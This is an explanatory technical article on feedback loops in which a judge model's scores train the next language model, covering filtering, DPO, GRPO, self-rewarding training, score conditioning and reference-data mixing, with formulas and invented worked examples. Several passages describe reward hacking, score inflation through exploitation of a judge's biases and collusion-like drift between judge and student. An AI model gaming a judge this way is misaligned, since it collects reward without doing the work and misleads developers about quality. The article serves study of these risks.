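# Feedback loops in which a judge model's scores train the next model

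## How do one model's scores get into the next model?

In a judge-model feedback loop, a model rather than a person scores the outputs that the next language model learns from. The scoring model is the judge and the model in training is the student, though one system can be both. In each round, called a generation, the student produces outputs, the judge scores them, and training on the scores produces a new student, whose outputs a judge scores in the next round. Errors in the scores can therefore compound over generations, but improvements can too, which is why developers build these loops.

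The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps: train a model to follow requests, collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model that predicts which answer people would prefer, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. Human labels are the expensive part. Most of the methods described below grew out of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which uses AI preferences instead of some or all of the human ones. In 2022 Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on a mix of human and AI preferences as part of their "Constitutional AI" method, but did not compare the two kinds of feedback directly. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in 2023, made that comparison. Human raters preferred the summaries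 of the model trained with AI feedback to those of a baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained with human feedback. The difference was not statistically significant, and by the paper's estimate the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

### From mark to model

A model might answer the question "Why does bread go stale faster in a refrigerator?" four times, and a judge might score the answers 4, 3, 2 and 1 out of 5. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used nearly this arrangement. Its judge prompt awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and each answer's score was the average of three gradings because single gradings varied. At this stage the scores are only numbers in a file, but they can get into the next model in five ways.

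One way is to filter answers by their scores. With a cut-off at 3, the student learns to imitate only the first two answers. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI did this when teaching its model to use software tools. A judge checked each simulated attempt against a rubric, a written list of success criteria, and Moonshot trained the model only on the attempts that passed.

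Developers also filter text that no student wrote. Pretraining corpora run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far too many for a large judge to mark, so developers often have the judge mark a sample and then train a small model to reproduce its marks on the rest. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), the large model Llama-3.3-70B marked web documents from 0 to 5, and those with 3 or more were used as examples of good text to train a small classifier. The choice of classifier mattered little in that study, where four variants ended with accuracies of roughly 0.49 to 0.53. *From Data to Device* (2026), on the German-first model ELMOD, describes the same two-stage method, which put 53% of the corpus in the lowest band, non-educational text. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a scorer built on the small model Qwen3-1.7B and a filter that kept only text averaging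 above 8.5 across ten criteria. In a small trial, 80 billion selected tokens gave a better model than 100 billion raw ones, in half the training steps.

Such filters can remove most of the documents. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) reports scoring 322 million documents on factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, and keeping only those above the median on all three. About 16% passed, compared with the 12.5% expected if the three scores were unrelated. A single filtering pass becomes part of a feedback loop when the web text already contains earlier models' output, or when a model trained on the filtered text does the next round of scoring.

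Preference pairs are a second route. Yuan and colleagues took the highest and lowest answers to each question and dropped ties, so here the 4-mark answer wins and the 1-mark answer loses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the student's probability of producing the winner relative to the loser, measured against a frozen reference model. For a question $x$, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, it minimises

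$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big),\qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $h(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable answer $y$ is under the student $\pi_\theta$ than under the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the pull of the reference. There is no separate reward model. The language model becomes an implicit one, in the description of *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026). A good deal of information disappears on the way: the two middle answers contribute nothing, and a pair marked 4 and 1 counts exactly as much as a pair marked 3 and 2.

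As a reinforcement-learning reward, all four marks count. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares each answer with the others to the same question by subtracting the group's mean mark and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The marks 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. Subtracting the mean from each mark and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less probable. The method saves memory because it needs no second network to predict how good an answer should be. One weakness, according to *A Brief Overview* (2026), is that each answer gets a single number, so the student gets no indication of which sentence earned it.

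The scores can be fractional. In the direct form of RLAIF, Lee and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If the judge puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3, the reward is 3.6 before rescaling.

Left alone, a student in reinforcement learning will go wherever the marks are highest. Most set-ups therefore subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the student's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard objective as

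$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,M(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

with $M$ as the reference, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the student closer to where it started. In a loop, a lot depends on which model serves as the reference. If every generation takes its predecessor, the penalty limits the length of each step but not the distance covered over many of them.

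Score conditioning puts the judge's mark in the student's input. The student learns to produce the answer that got a 4 when it sees the question with "mark: 4", and the answer that got a 1 when it sees the same question with "mark: 1". After training, users ask for a 5. Training doesn't discard or penalize any answers, so the student also learns what poor ones look like. A request for a 5 may call for a better answer than any the student saw for that question.

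In the fifth route, the scores train the next judge. In the original form of RLAIF, a large model's preferences train a smaller reward model, which Lee and colleagues describe as a kind of distillation (training one model to imitate another). Yuan and colleagues wanted a judge that could justify its marks, but their human data contained only rankings. They had a model write assessments and kept those whose marks ranked the answers in the same order as people had. Many answers received a 4, so they also removed some assessments with the most common marks, leaving 1,630 training examples. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses no human labels and relies instead on consistency among the model's own outputs.

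A judge that becomes more lenient affects these routes differently. Suppose it adds one mark to every answer, so the four answers now get 5, 4, 3 and 2. The preference pair stays the same, and so do the GRPO values, because the mean also rises by one. A filter with its cut-off at 3 now admits an answer it used to reject, while a filter that cuts at the median, as in *Edu-QuRating*, keeps the same answers as before. Under score conditioning, the label "4" now goes to work that used to earn a 3. A new judge trained on these marks learns the lenient scale as the correct one.

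### What changes between generations

The student changes in every generation. What happens to the judge separates four kinds of loop.

A fixed outside judge is the simplest kind to reason about. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA built its judge from Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. NVIDIA trained the judge on preference data to describe the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then score each for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The student model wrote 16 answers per prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and had the judge compare each with its neighbour, in both orders to cancel any preference for whichever came first. The student's responses grew rapidly longer during training, mostly in the reasoning, which the judge never saw. NVIDIA added a length adjustment that cut verbosity by 30% without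 loss of accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also used a judge built on Qwen3-235B.

But a fixed judge can become outdated. Lee and colleagues note that a reward model is trained on the initial student's outputs, which later students' answers resemble less and less. Retraining the judge each round on the latest student's outputs remedies this but takes time. Newer research methods include this retraining. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists two that alternate between training a model that writes rubrics and training a judge that applies them, and another, EvoRubrics, that trains the rubric writer together with the student.

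In self-rewarding training, one model is both student and judge. Lee and colleagues had already tried a mild version for helpful dialogue, in which the judge was a frozen copy of the checkpoint the student started from. Raters preferred the result to the baseline 66% of the time. Yuan and colleagues let the judge change with the student over three iterations. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-32B graded itself throughout reinforcement learning, a set-up the paper calls "a moving target".

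Self-judging has since spread to large open-weight models. Kimi K2 ranks its own answers in pairwise comparisons on tasks with no checkable solution, such as creative writing. Its rubrics include some that Moonshot AI wrote to discourage reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the intended work. Moonshot AI also keeps training the model's judging on tasks whose answers a program can verify, hoping that better judgement there carries over to essays and advice. These tasks provide an anchor, a source of truth outside the loop, but only an indirect one, because unit tests don't measure the quality of a poem.

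Moonshot AI used Kimi K2 to check answers to synthetic visual puzzles while training its successor, K2.5, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). K2 also supplied some of the candidate responses from which K2.5 learned. For general tasks, Moonshot had models assign rewards using several alternative rubrics, to keep K2.5 from overfitting to any one of them.

DeepSeek's practice has changed quickly. In January 2025 it trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with only rule-based rewards, for correct answers and proper format, because a neural reward model might lead to reward hacking at scale, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses simple checks for easily verified tasks. For other tasks, the model being trained judges its own answers, and reinforcement learning improves both its answering and its judging, with only a small set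 of human annotations. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but it is assessing its own system, in which the judge and the model being trained share the same weights. DeepSeek also adds a step between the scores and the final model. It trained separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distilled more than ten of them into the final one, so the scores the specialists received affect it indirectly.

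In the remaining kind of loop, several models answer and each scores the others' answers. *ConsistRM* mentions collaborative reward schemes among the label-free research methods. NVIDIA, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek chose other arrangements for the models above.

### Three suspected effects and how to measure them

Score inflation is a rise in scores without a matching rise in quality. It has two causes, which call for different remedies. In scale drift, the judge now gives the same output a higher score. In exploitation, the student has learned to produce what the judge wrongly rewards. Rescoring an archive of old answers helps distinguish the two, because if the current judge scores them higher than its predecessor did, the scale has drifted. A frozen judge's scale cannot drift, so any inflation must come from exploitation.

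Detecting inflation requires a second measure of quality that is never used in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports such a measure, a "gold" rating on the Elo scale used in chess. One student was trained under a judge that had received special training and reasoned before giving its verdicts. The student's rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A student trained under the off-the-shelf version of that judge was rated 542 at the same step, so the ranking of the two judges depends on when training stops.

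Testing a judge in advance is not enough to show whether its scores will train a good model. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks of judging skill, and each then supervised the training of the same student model. Reward rose steadily under both judges, but under one of them the student's average performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

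Homogenisation means that outputs become more alike, within one model or between models. To measure it within a model, researchers can put the same question to each generation many times and track the average similarity between answers, using shared wording or the distance between numerical representations of their meaning. To measure it between models, they can compare different models' answers to the same question. Sampling settings and answer length need to stay constant, since both affect similarity. The choice of questions also matters, because near-identical answers are a loss when the task is to write a short story, but not when the question is about stale bread and every answer gives the same correct chemistry.

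Collusion-like drift, in which judge and student move away from the intended goal together without any agreement between them, is the hardest to catch. The loop can look healthy from inside because the judge approves of what the student does, so measurement has to come from outside. For example, people or a judge from an unrelated model family can score every generation, to show whether their disagreement with the loop's own judge grows. Yuan and colleagues did part of this when they checked each iteration's judge against human rankings on held-out data. A controlled experiment can instead keep the training fixed and vary the judge. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies whether hidden traits pass through a judge's scores, compares students this way, using GRPO with eight short answers per prompt, 80 training steps and a KL penalty of 0.04.

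## What does repeated selection by one judge do to a model's outputs?

In the simplest loop, the judge never changes and a filter keeps only the answers with the top score. We can predict the result with a few lines of algebra.

Because a judge's marks vary from one reading to the next, an output $x$ has a chance $q(x)$ of earning the top mark. If the student of generation $t$ produces $x$ with probability $p_t(x)$, then $x$ makes up a share of the filtered set proportional to $p_t(x)\,q(x)$. A student that imitates the filtered set perfectly has

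$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,q(x)}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_x p_t(x)\,q(x)$$

where $Z_t$ is the pass rate, the fraction of all outputs that get the top mark. Outputs with a better-than-average chance gain share and the rest lose it. After $k$ rounds,

$$p_k(x)\;\propto\;p_0(x)\,q(x)^k$$

The formula also describes reward-weighted regression, a family of reinforcement-learning methods older than language models. In these methods, a learner tries actions and then imitates them, giving more weight to those that brought higher returns. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that each exact update multiplies an action's probability by its expected return and divides by the average return.

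Repeated selection compounds small advantages. If one output passes 90% of the time and another 85%, the first gains on the second by a factor of only 1.06 per round, but by 1.8 after ten rounds and almost 10 after forty. This compounding doesn't occur with a perfectly consistent judge and a fixed cut-off, because every $q$ is then 0 or 1, so $q^k=q$ and only the first round changes the distribution. A relative cut-off rises with the student's scores, so later rounds continue to narrow the distribution. With a consistent judge and no ties, keeping the better half each time leaves only outputs from the top 1 in 1,024 of the starting distribution after ten rounds.

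### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student model answers a certain kind of question in three ways. Type A answers are plain, and 80% of them are right. Type B answers are a little smoother, and 70% are right. Type C answers are fluent and confident, and only 40% are right. The judge scores fluent answers higher, giving the top mark with probability 0.5 to type A, 0.6 to type B and 0.9 to type C. At the start, 60% of the student's answers are type A, 30% are type B and 10% are type C.

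| | A | B | C | Pass rate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| After 1 round | 53% | 32% | 16% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After 5 rounds | 19% | 23% | 58% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| After 10 rounds | 2% | 5% | 94% | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Settled, with 20% reference data | 26% | 17% | 57% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Settled, with 50% reference data | 51% | 30% | 19% | 0.61 | 0.69 |

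The pass rate climbs from 0.57 to 0.88 while accuracy falls from 0.73 to 0.42, so a developer who watches only the pass rate misses the decline. This is score inflation by exploitation. One in ten of the student's answers already exploited the judge's weakness, so training did not have to produce that behavior. Type B's share grows for two rounds, then shrinks once type C has pushed the average pass rate above type B's 0.6.

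The same algebra gives the change in any other property of the outputs. If $a(x)$ is the chance that output $x$ is right, average accuracy changes in one round by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(a,q)}{Z_t}$$

the covariance between being right and passing, divided by the pass rate. Replace $a$ with $q$ and the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative, so under a fixed judge the expected pass rate cannot fall. Accuracy has no such protection. It rises only while right answers are also the likelier ones to pass, among the outputs the student is producing at that point.

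That last condition matters because the mix keeps changing. In a second invented case, types A, B and C start at 60%, 39% and 1% of answers. Their chances of earning top marks are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and their chances of being right are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The judge is correct to prefer B to A and is mistaken only about C, which is rare at the start. Accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.78 over six rounds as B replaces A, then falls to 0.72 by round ten and 0.34 by round twenty as C takes over. The judge stays the same throughout, and it would have done well in a test on the starting student's answers.

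### Many rounds as one stronger reward

Filtering looks gentler than reinforcement learning, since the student only ever imitates. In the exact theory they are the same operation. The KL-penalised objective of the previous section, with reward $r$, reference model $M$ and penalty strength $\beta$, has a single best solution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{M(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The short proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) rewrites the objective as a constant minus a multiple of the KL divergence between the student and $\pi^*$, and that divergence is zero only when the two are identical.

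Setting $r=\log q$ and $\beta=1$ turns the solution into $M(y)\,q(y)/Z$, which is one round of filtering. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same expression for verbal feedback, where the implied reward is the logarithm of the chance that an answer earns praise. Because of the logarithm, only ratios matter, so going from a 1% chance of passing to 2% adds as much reward as going from 45% to 90%.

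Since $q^k=e^{k\log q}$, $k$ rounds of filtering give the solution for $k$ times the reward or, equivalently, for a penalty $k$ times weaker. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this more generally. If each student becomes the reference for the next, $K$ exact rounds at penalty $\beta$ produce the same model as a single run from the original at $\beta/K$. Ten generations at $\beta=1$ are therefore equivalent to one at $\beta=0.1$.

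Conversely, according to *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), keeping each output with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\alpha}$ yields exact samples from the KL-penalised solution with penalty $\alpha$. This rule keeps few outputs when $\alpha$ is small, so developers tend to keep a fixed fraction instead.

How the scores weight the training data affects the trained model's accuracy. Shu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that the original model had written and an automatic checker had scored. The original model scored 55.8% on the MATH benchmark. Weighting each answer by its raw reward raised this to 58.4%, while the exponential weights that match the KL-penalised solution raised it to 62.0%. These were single runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

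### Picking one output from several

Much real selection is comparative. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, the user enlarges a favourite, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged ones. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when the next model trains on such picks. In their model of the loop, each round produces $K$ outputs and the chooser takes output $x_i$ with probability

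$$\frac{e^{r(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

The paper has human choosers in mind, but the algebra applies equally to a judge model whose choices follow this rule.

One round multiplies an output's probability by a factor between 0 and $K$, so a small $K$ limits how much a round can raise any output's probability. As $K$ grows, the factor approaches $e^{r(x)}$ divided by its average, which is the filtering rule with $e^r$ in place of $q$. Ferbach and colleagues note that in this limit, $t$ rounds amount to RLHF with a penalty of $1/t$. For finite $K$ this is an approximation. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error near the best-scoring outputs on the order of $\sqrt{\log K/K}$, which shrinks slowly as $K$ grows.

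The convergence results rest on strong assumptions. The reward never changes and has a ceiling $r_*$, the starting model sometimes produces outputs at or arbitrarily near that ceiling, and every new model reproduces the selected distribution exactly. Then the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

so progress is fastest while the outputs still differ in quality by the chooser's lights. The variance eventually vanishes. If the starting model gives some probability to outputs exactly at the ceiling, the loop converges to the starting model restricted to those outputs.

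More than one output can survive in that limit, because outputs that tie for the top reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. If a judge gives full marks to a thousand different short stories, the variety among them remains, but if it slightly prefers one, repeated selection eventually eliminates the other 999. How much variety survives therefore depends on how finely the judge distinguishes among the top outputs. Falahati and colleagues show that selection by conflicting preferences can also preserve variety.

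Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward was a classifier's probability of "airplane", the model ended up producing airplanes, as the theory predicts. A second experiment, closer to what a developer might do by accident, rewarded the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The class proportions still grew steadily more unequal, because the classifier's confidence is higher for some classes than others.

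### Mixing in reference data

Suppose each training set contains a fraction $\eta$ of selected outputs and a fraction $1-\eta$ of reference data with the starting mix. The mix then stops changing at

$$p(x)=(1-\eta)\,p_0(x)\,\frac{Z}{Z-\eta\,q(x)}$$

with $Z$ again the pass rate, now at the level where the shares sum to one. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, give this closed form for large $K$, with an exponentiated reward in place of $q$. For the first invented example with 20% reference data, $Z$ comes to 0.746 and the shares settle near 26, 17 and 57%. Type C still gains almost sixfold, but it no longer takes everything. With 50% reference data, C stops at 19% and accuracy at 0.69.

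The reference data in this example contain no information about which answers are right, so they pull the student back towards its starting mix whether or not the judge was making it worse. If the judge's preferences had been perfectly sound, with each type's chance of being right equal to its chance of a top mark, ten rounds of pure selection would have raised accuracy from 0.57 to 0.88. With 20% reference data, accuracy would have stalled at 0.75.

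Ferbach and colleagues prove both halves of this trade-off for choices among $K$ outputs. When the loop starts from the reference distribution, the average of $e^r$ stays above its starting value by an amount that depends on how much the starting outputs vary. The distance from the reference distribution is also limited. In terms of $\eta$, their bound is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\le\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta K}\qquad\text{if }\eta<\tfrac1K$$

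Each round of selection can multiply a share by at most $K$, and only a fraction $\eta$ of the training set has been through selection, so runaway growth is impossible if $\eta K$ is below 1. With four candidates per choice ($K = 4$), this condition holds when selected outputs make up less than a quarter of the training data.

The bound is probably stricter than necessary. In the CIFAR-10 test with a mixed training set, selected images made up a third of the set. The bound covers that share only when $K$ is 2, and the experiment kept one image in twenty. The class proportions still stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

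Adding real data is less effective when an attacker manipulates the judge's selections. On the same image set, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) mixed real images with manipulated selections. The real images pulled the outputs back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount of real data did not defend against the attack.

### When the preferences change too

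With a fixed judge, the starting mix of outputs affects how long the winning output takes to dominate but not which output wins, provided the student produces it at all. This changes once the student's outputs influence the judge. Wei and colleagues (October 2026) represent the judge's preferences as a direction in a space of features, such as tone or topic. An output scores higher the more closely its features point in that direction. After every round, the preferences move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

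Without reference data, every possible output is then a resting point of the system. If the model produces only that output and the preferences match its features, neither changes. If the output's features also differ from all others', a model that starts close enough to it, with preferences that lean the same way, converges on it. The paper calls this "winner lock-in". An early lead can therefore decide which output wins, whereas under a fixed judge only the scores would.

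Wei and colleagues write about people whose tastes adapt to what they see. A self-rewarding model might fit this description if training on the outputs it scores highest makes it score them even higher, but whether this happens is an empirical question that the theorem does not address. A judge retrained on fresh human labels need not behave this way.

Enough reference data removes the dependence on the start, and the loop then has one resting point that it reaches from anywhere. The proof requires

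$$\eta\,(L_p+2L_w)<1$$

where $L_p$ and $L_w$ limit how far a small change in the model or in the preferences can spread in one round. Both grow exponentially with $\tau$, the sharpness of the choices. With the constants in the paper, $L_p$ is always above 6, so selected data must stay below a sixth of the training set even for a nearly indifferent chooser. At $\tau=5$, the value in the main experiments, the permitted share is less than one part in ten billion. The theorem establishes that a safe share exists, but is no guide to how large it is in practice.

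The experiments are more encouraging, because adding real images to the training set limited the drift towards the chooser's preference. Without real images as reference data, a chooser that initially preferred airplanes raised their share of an image model's outputs from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and one that initially preferred cats drove the outputs towards cats. When real images made up 90% of each training set, the classes stayed close to even whichever class the chooser initially preferred. When they made up half, airplanes levelled off at around 50%.

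However, these runs provide little evidence about changing preferences, because the judge's preferences moved by only 1% per round. After 20 rounds, the original direction still had about 82% of the weight. A judge with a fixed preference for airplanes would also have produced airplanes. In a run where preferences moved by 30% per round, airplanes took over more slowly, because the balanced mix on offer at first diluted the judge's preference for them.

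The composition of the reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four image classes to stay at or above 8% of the output. When evenly balanced reference data made up half the training set, all four fell short, at 5.9 to 7.7%. When the reference data was weighted towards those classes, they stayed at 8.4 to 11.3%, even though it made up only a third of the training set. The total cost was slightly higher because the weighted data used rarer images.

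### What the formulas leave out

In the formulas, an output can become very unlikely but never disappears entirely. In practice it can, because a real training set is finite. Shu and colleagues point out that an output with probability $p$ is missing from $N$ samples with probability $(1-p)^N$. Further passes over the same samples cannot bring it back, so rare content can vanish by chance even when the judge scores it highly.

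Real student models also imitate their training data imperfectly. The proof by Štrupl and colleagues holds only without function approximation, which rules out neural networks. Shu and colleagues allow for imperfect fitting by adding an error term for each round, so their guarantee weakens as the errors accumulate. Wei and colleagues observed such errors directly in an image model whose pictures grew blurrier with each generation. It reached only 58 to 59% airplanes after ten rounds, partly because the classifier's confidence in its labels fell. The small language model GPT-2, trained on news stories, passed 90% sports by round ten under pure selection, in line with the theory. But its mix of topics was uneven even when it trained only on evenly balanced real stories, and the mix fluctuated between rounds instead of settling.

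The theory also doesn't account for new outputs. Multiplying by $q$ only reweights what the first student could already produce, so an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every answer, so learning from one answer changes the probability of others that nobody sampled. This may lead a student to better answers than any in its first training set, or to a kind of answer that the judge has never marked and overrates even more than type C. We cannot predict which will happen from a theory that takes $q$ as given.

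## How does conditioning on a score differ from being rewarded by it?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, whether or not the user later asks for a high score. Score conditioning teaches the student which answers go with which scores, and the student favors good answers only when someone requests a high score. With a perfectly trained student and an unchanging judge, the two methods can lead to the same model. In practice, they differ in what the student learns from poor answers and in how they fail when scores are noisy or change meaning between generations.

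A developer can turn score conditioning into a loop by asking the student for answers that would earn the top score, having the judge score them, and training the next student to imitate them, with each answer labelled with the score it received. If the student aims for a 5 and earns a 3, the answer is still a correct example of a 3, so the developer can train on every answer.

Conditioning on a score comes from research on games and robots. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed that a learner should take the desired reward as an input and predict the action, instead of predicting the reward. The learner is given commands of the form "get this much reward within this much time" and learns to follow them from past experience, including accidental successes. The companion paper, *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and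 colleagues, 2019), implemented this with a store of past attempts and drew new commands from those with the highest returns. The Decision Transformer of 2021 applied essentially one round of the same procedure to recorded data.

### Good and bad labels in pretraining text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used the labels during pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They split documents into sentences, and code into lines, and had an automatic scorer rate each piece. In front of each piece they put a special token meaning "good" if the score reached a threshold, or one meaning "bad" if it did not. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model to predict 3.32 billion tokens of this labelled text. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" token.

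Despite the paper's title, software rather than people rated the text. A classifier scored toxicity, a detector counted items of personal information such as names and phone numbers, and a style checker counted formatting faults in Python code. The model's own text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional pretraining, and the conditional score was still falling when training ended.

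Filtering was a strong alternative and gave the best scores on code style, but on two of the three tasks it did the most damage to general ability, measured by how far the model's predictions were from GPT-3's. Conditional training lets a model learn grammar and facts from the bad text that filtering removes, and the model can still avoid imitating that text when asked for good text. It roughly matched ordinary pretraining on language tasks but did worse on a coding test. The vocabulary of its text became slightly less varied but did not collapse.

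Labelling from the start of training also helped. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout training and 0.0018 with labels only from the halfway point, and the gap widened when labelling started even later. Korbak and colleagues also mention follow-up work on Google's PaLM 2 that got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data.

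These figures are limited as evidence about feedback loops. The same scorers labelled the training text and graded the finished models, so the study could not detect text that they wrongly scored as good. It also covered only one generation of models. Models trained with the labels were still vulnerable to attack. Over ten rounds of an automated search for prompts that provoke bad output, their scores kept getting worse with no clear plateau.

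One reason such labels can fail is that the model reads them in the same input as ordinary text. If the prompt contains enough hostile text, the model may treat a hostile continuation as more likely than the label suggests. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the labels their own encoder, which the text-generating part of the model can read but not alter. Its 3-billion-parameter model replaces the good/bad pair with 844 controls, each describing a feature of the coming text. The model resisted adversarial prompts that defeated prompt-based steering of comparable open models. Because the controls describe content instead of grading it, the study advances the conditioning method but does not test conditioning on a judge's scores.

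### Asking for praise

Luo and colleagues replaced the score with a written critique. A score of 0.8 could mean "redundant but correct" or "compact but full of typos", and there is no way to tell which from the number alone. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy.

In the offline stage for mathematics, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight answers to each problem. The researchers kept only the problems that had both right and wrong answers, and picked one of each per problem. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote a critique of each chosen answer. The student learned to produce the answer given the problem and the critique, with the same training loss for praised and criticised answers. This selection step required answer-checking and data filtering, although the paper presents the method as free of both.

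The claim that asking for praise solves a reward problem follows from Bayes' rule. Let $M(y\mid x)$ be the original model's probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, and $q(c\mid x,y)$ the chance that the judge responds with critique $c$. A student that fits the data perfectly has

$$P(y\mid x,c)=\frac{M(y\mid x)\,q(c\mid x,y)}{P(c\mid x)},\qquad P(c\mid x)=\sum_{y'}M(y'\mid x)\,q(c\mid x,y')$$

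For a piece of praise $c^+$, this is the previous section's solution to the KL-penalised objective with reward $\log q(c^+\mid x,y)$ and penalty strength 1.

Training a model to imitate labelled answers and then asking it for answers with the "praised" label therefore gives exactly the model that the penalised reward favours. If the judge praises every correct answer and no incorrect one, the student gives only correct answers, in their original proportions. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) similarly describes alignment in general as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer.

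The student matches $P$ only for critiques that can occur in its training data, so the proof does not cover requests for praise that no answer ever received. Also, the penalised objective amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the student and $P$ in one direction, but training minimises it in the other, because a developer can collect critiques but usually cannot compute their probabilities. Both divergences are zero at the same model, but minimising them can produce different models if the student is too small or too briefly trained to reach it.

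In the online stage, the researchers request praise, collect the answers, get a fresh critique of each and train on the answers with their new critiques. If the request is always the same $c^+$, the paper's formula for one exact round reduces to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x,c^+)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x,c^+)\,q(c^+\mid x,y)$$

which is the reweighting formula for repeated filtering. The offline stage supplies one factor of $q$ and $t$ online rounds supply $t$ more, equivalent to a KL penalty of $1/(t+1)$. When the user asks for praise, then, a conditioned student drifts as a filtered or rewarded one would. Real critiques seldom repeat word for word, so the actual method also relies on the model to treat similar praise alike.

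The table gives average accuracy in percent, over five mathematics benchmarks and three of general reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtering for correct answers | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Conditioning, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtering, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Conditioning, offline then online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

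Conditioning with the online stage did about as well as the best reward-based method. Its 0.3-point lead is smaller than the effect of ordinary training choices. For example, its mathematics average was 35.3 with one training update per round instead of four. Cheaper, vaguer critiques in the style of casual users reduced performance by a further 2.5 points.

The student had learned what the critiques meant. On the MATH500 benchmark, the offline model got 68.5% right when the input contained full praise and 17.1% when it contained a description of an incoherent answer. The original model scored 63.8%, so learning to write bad answers on request did not stop the student from writing good ones. But anyone who controls the critique in the input can make the student write bad answers, whereas a student trained by reward takes no such input.

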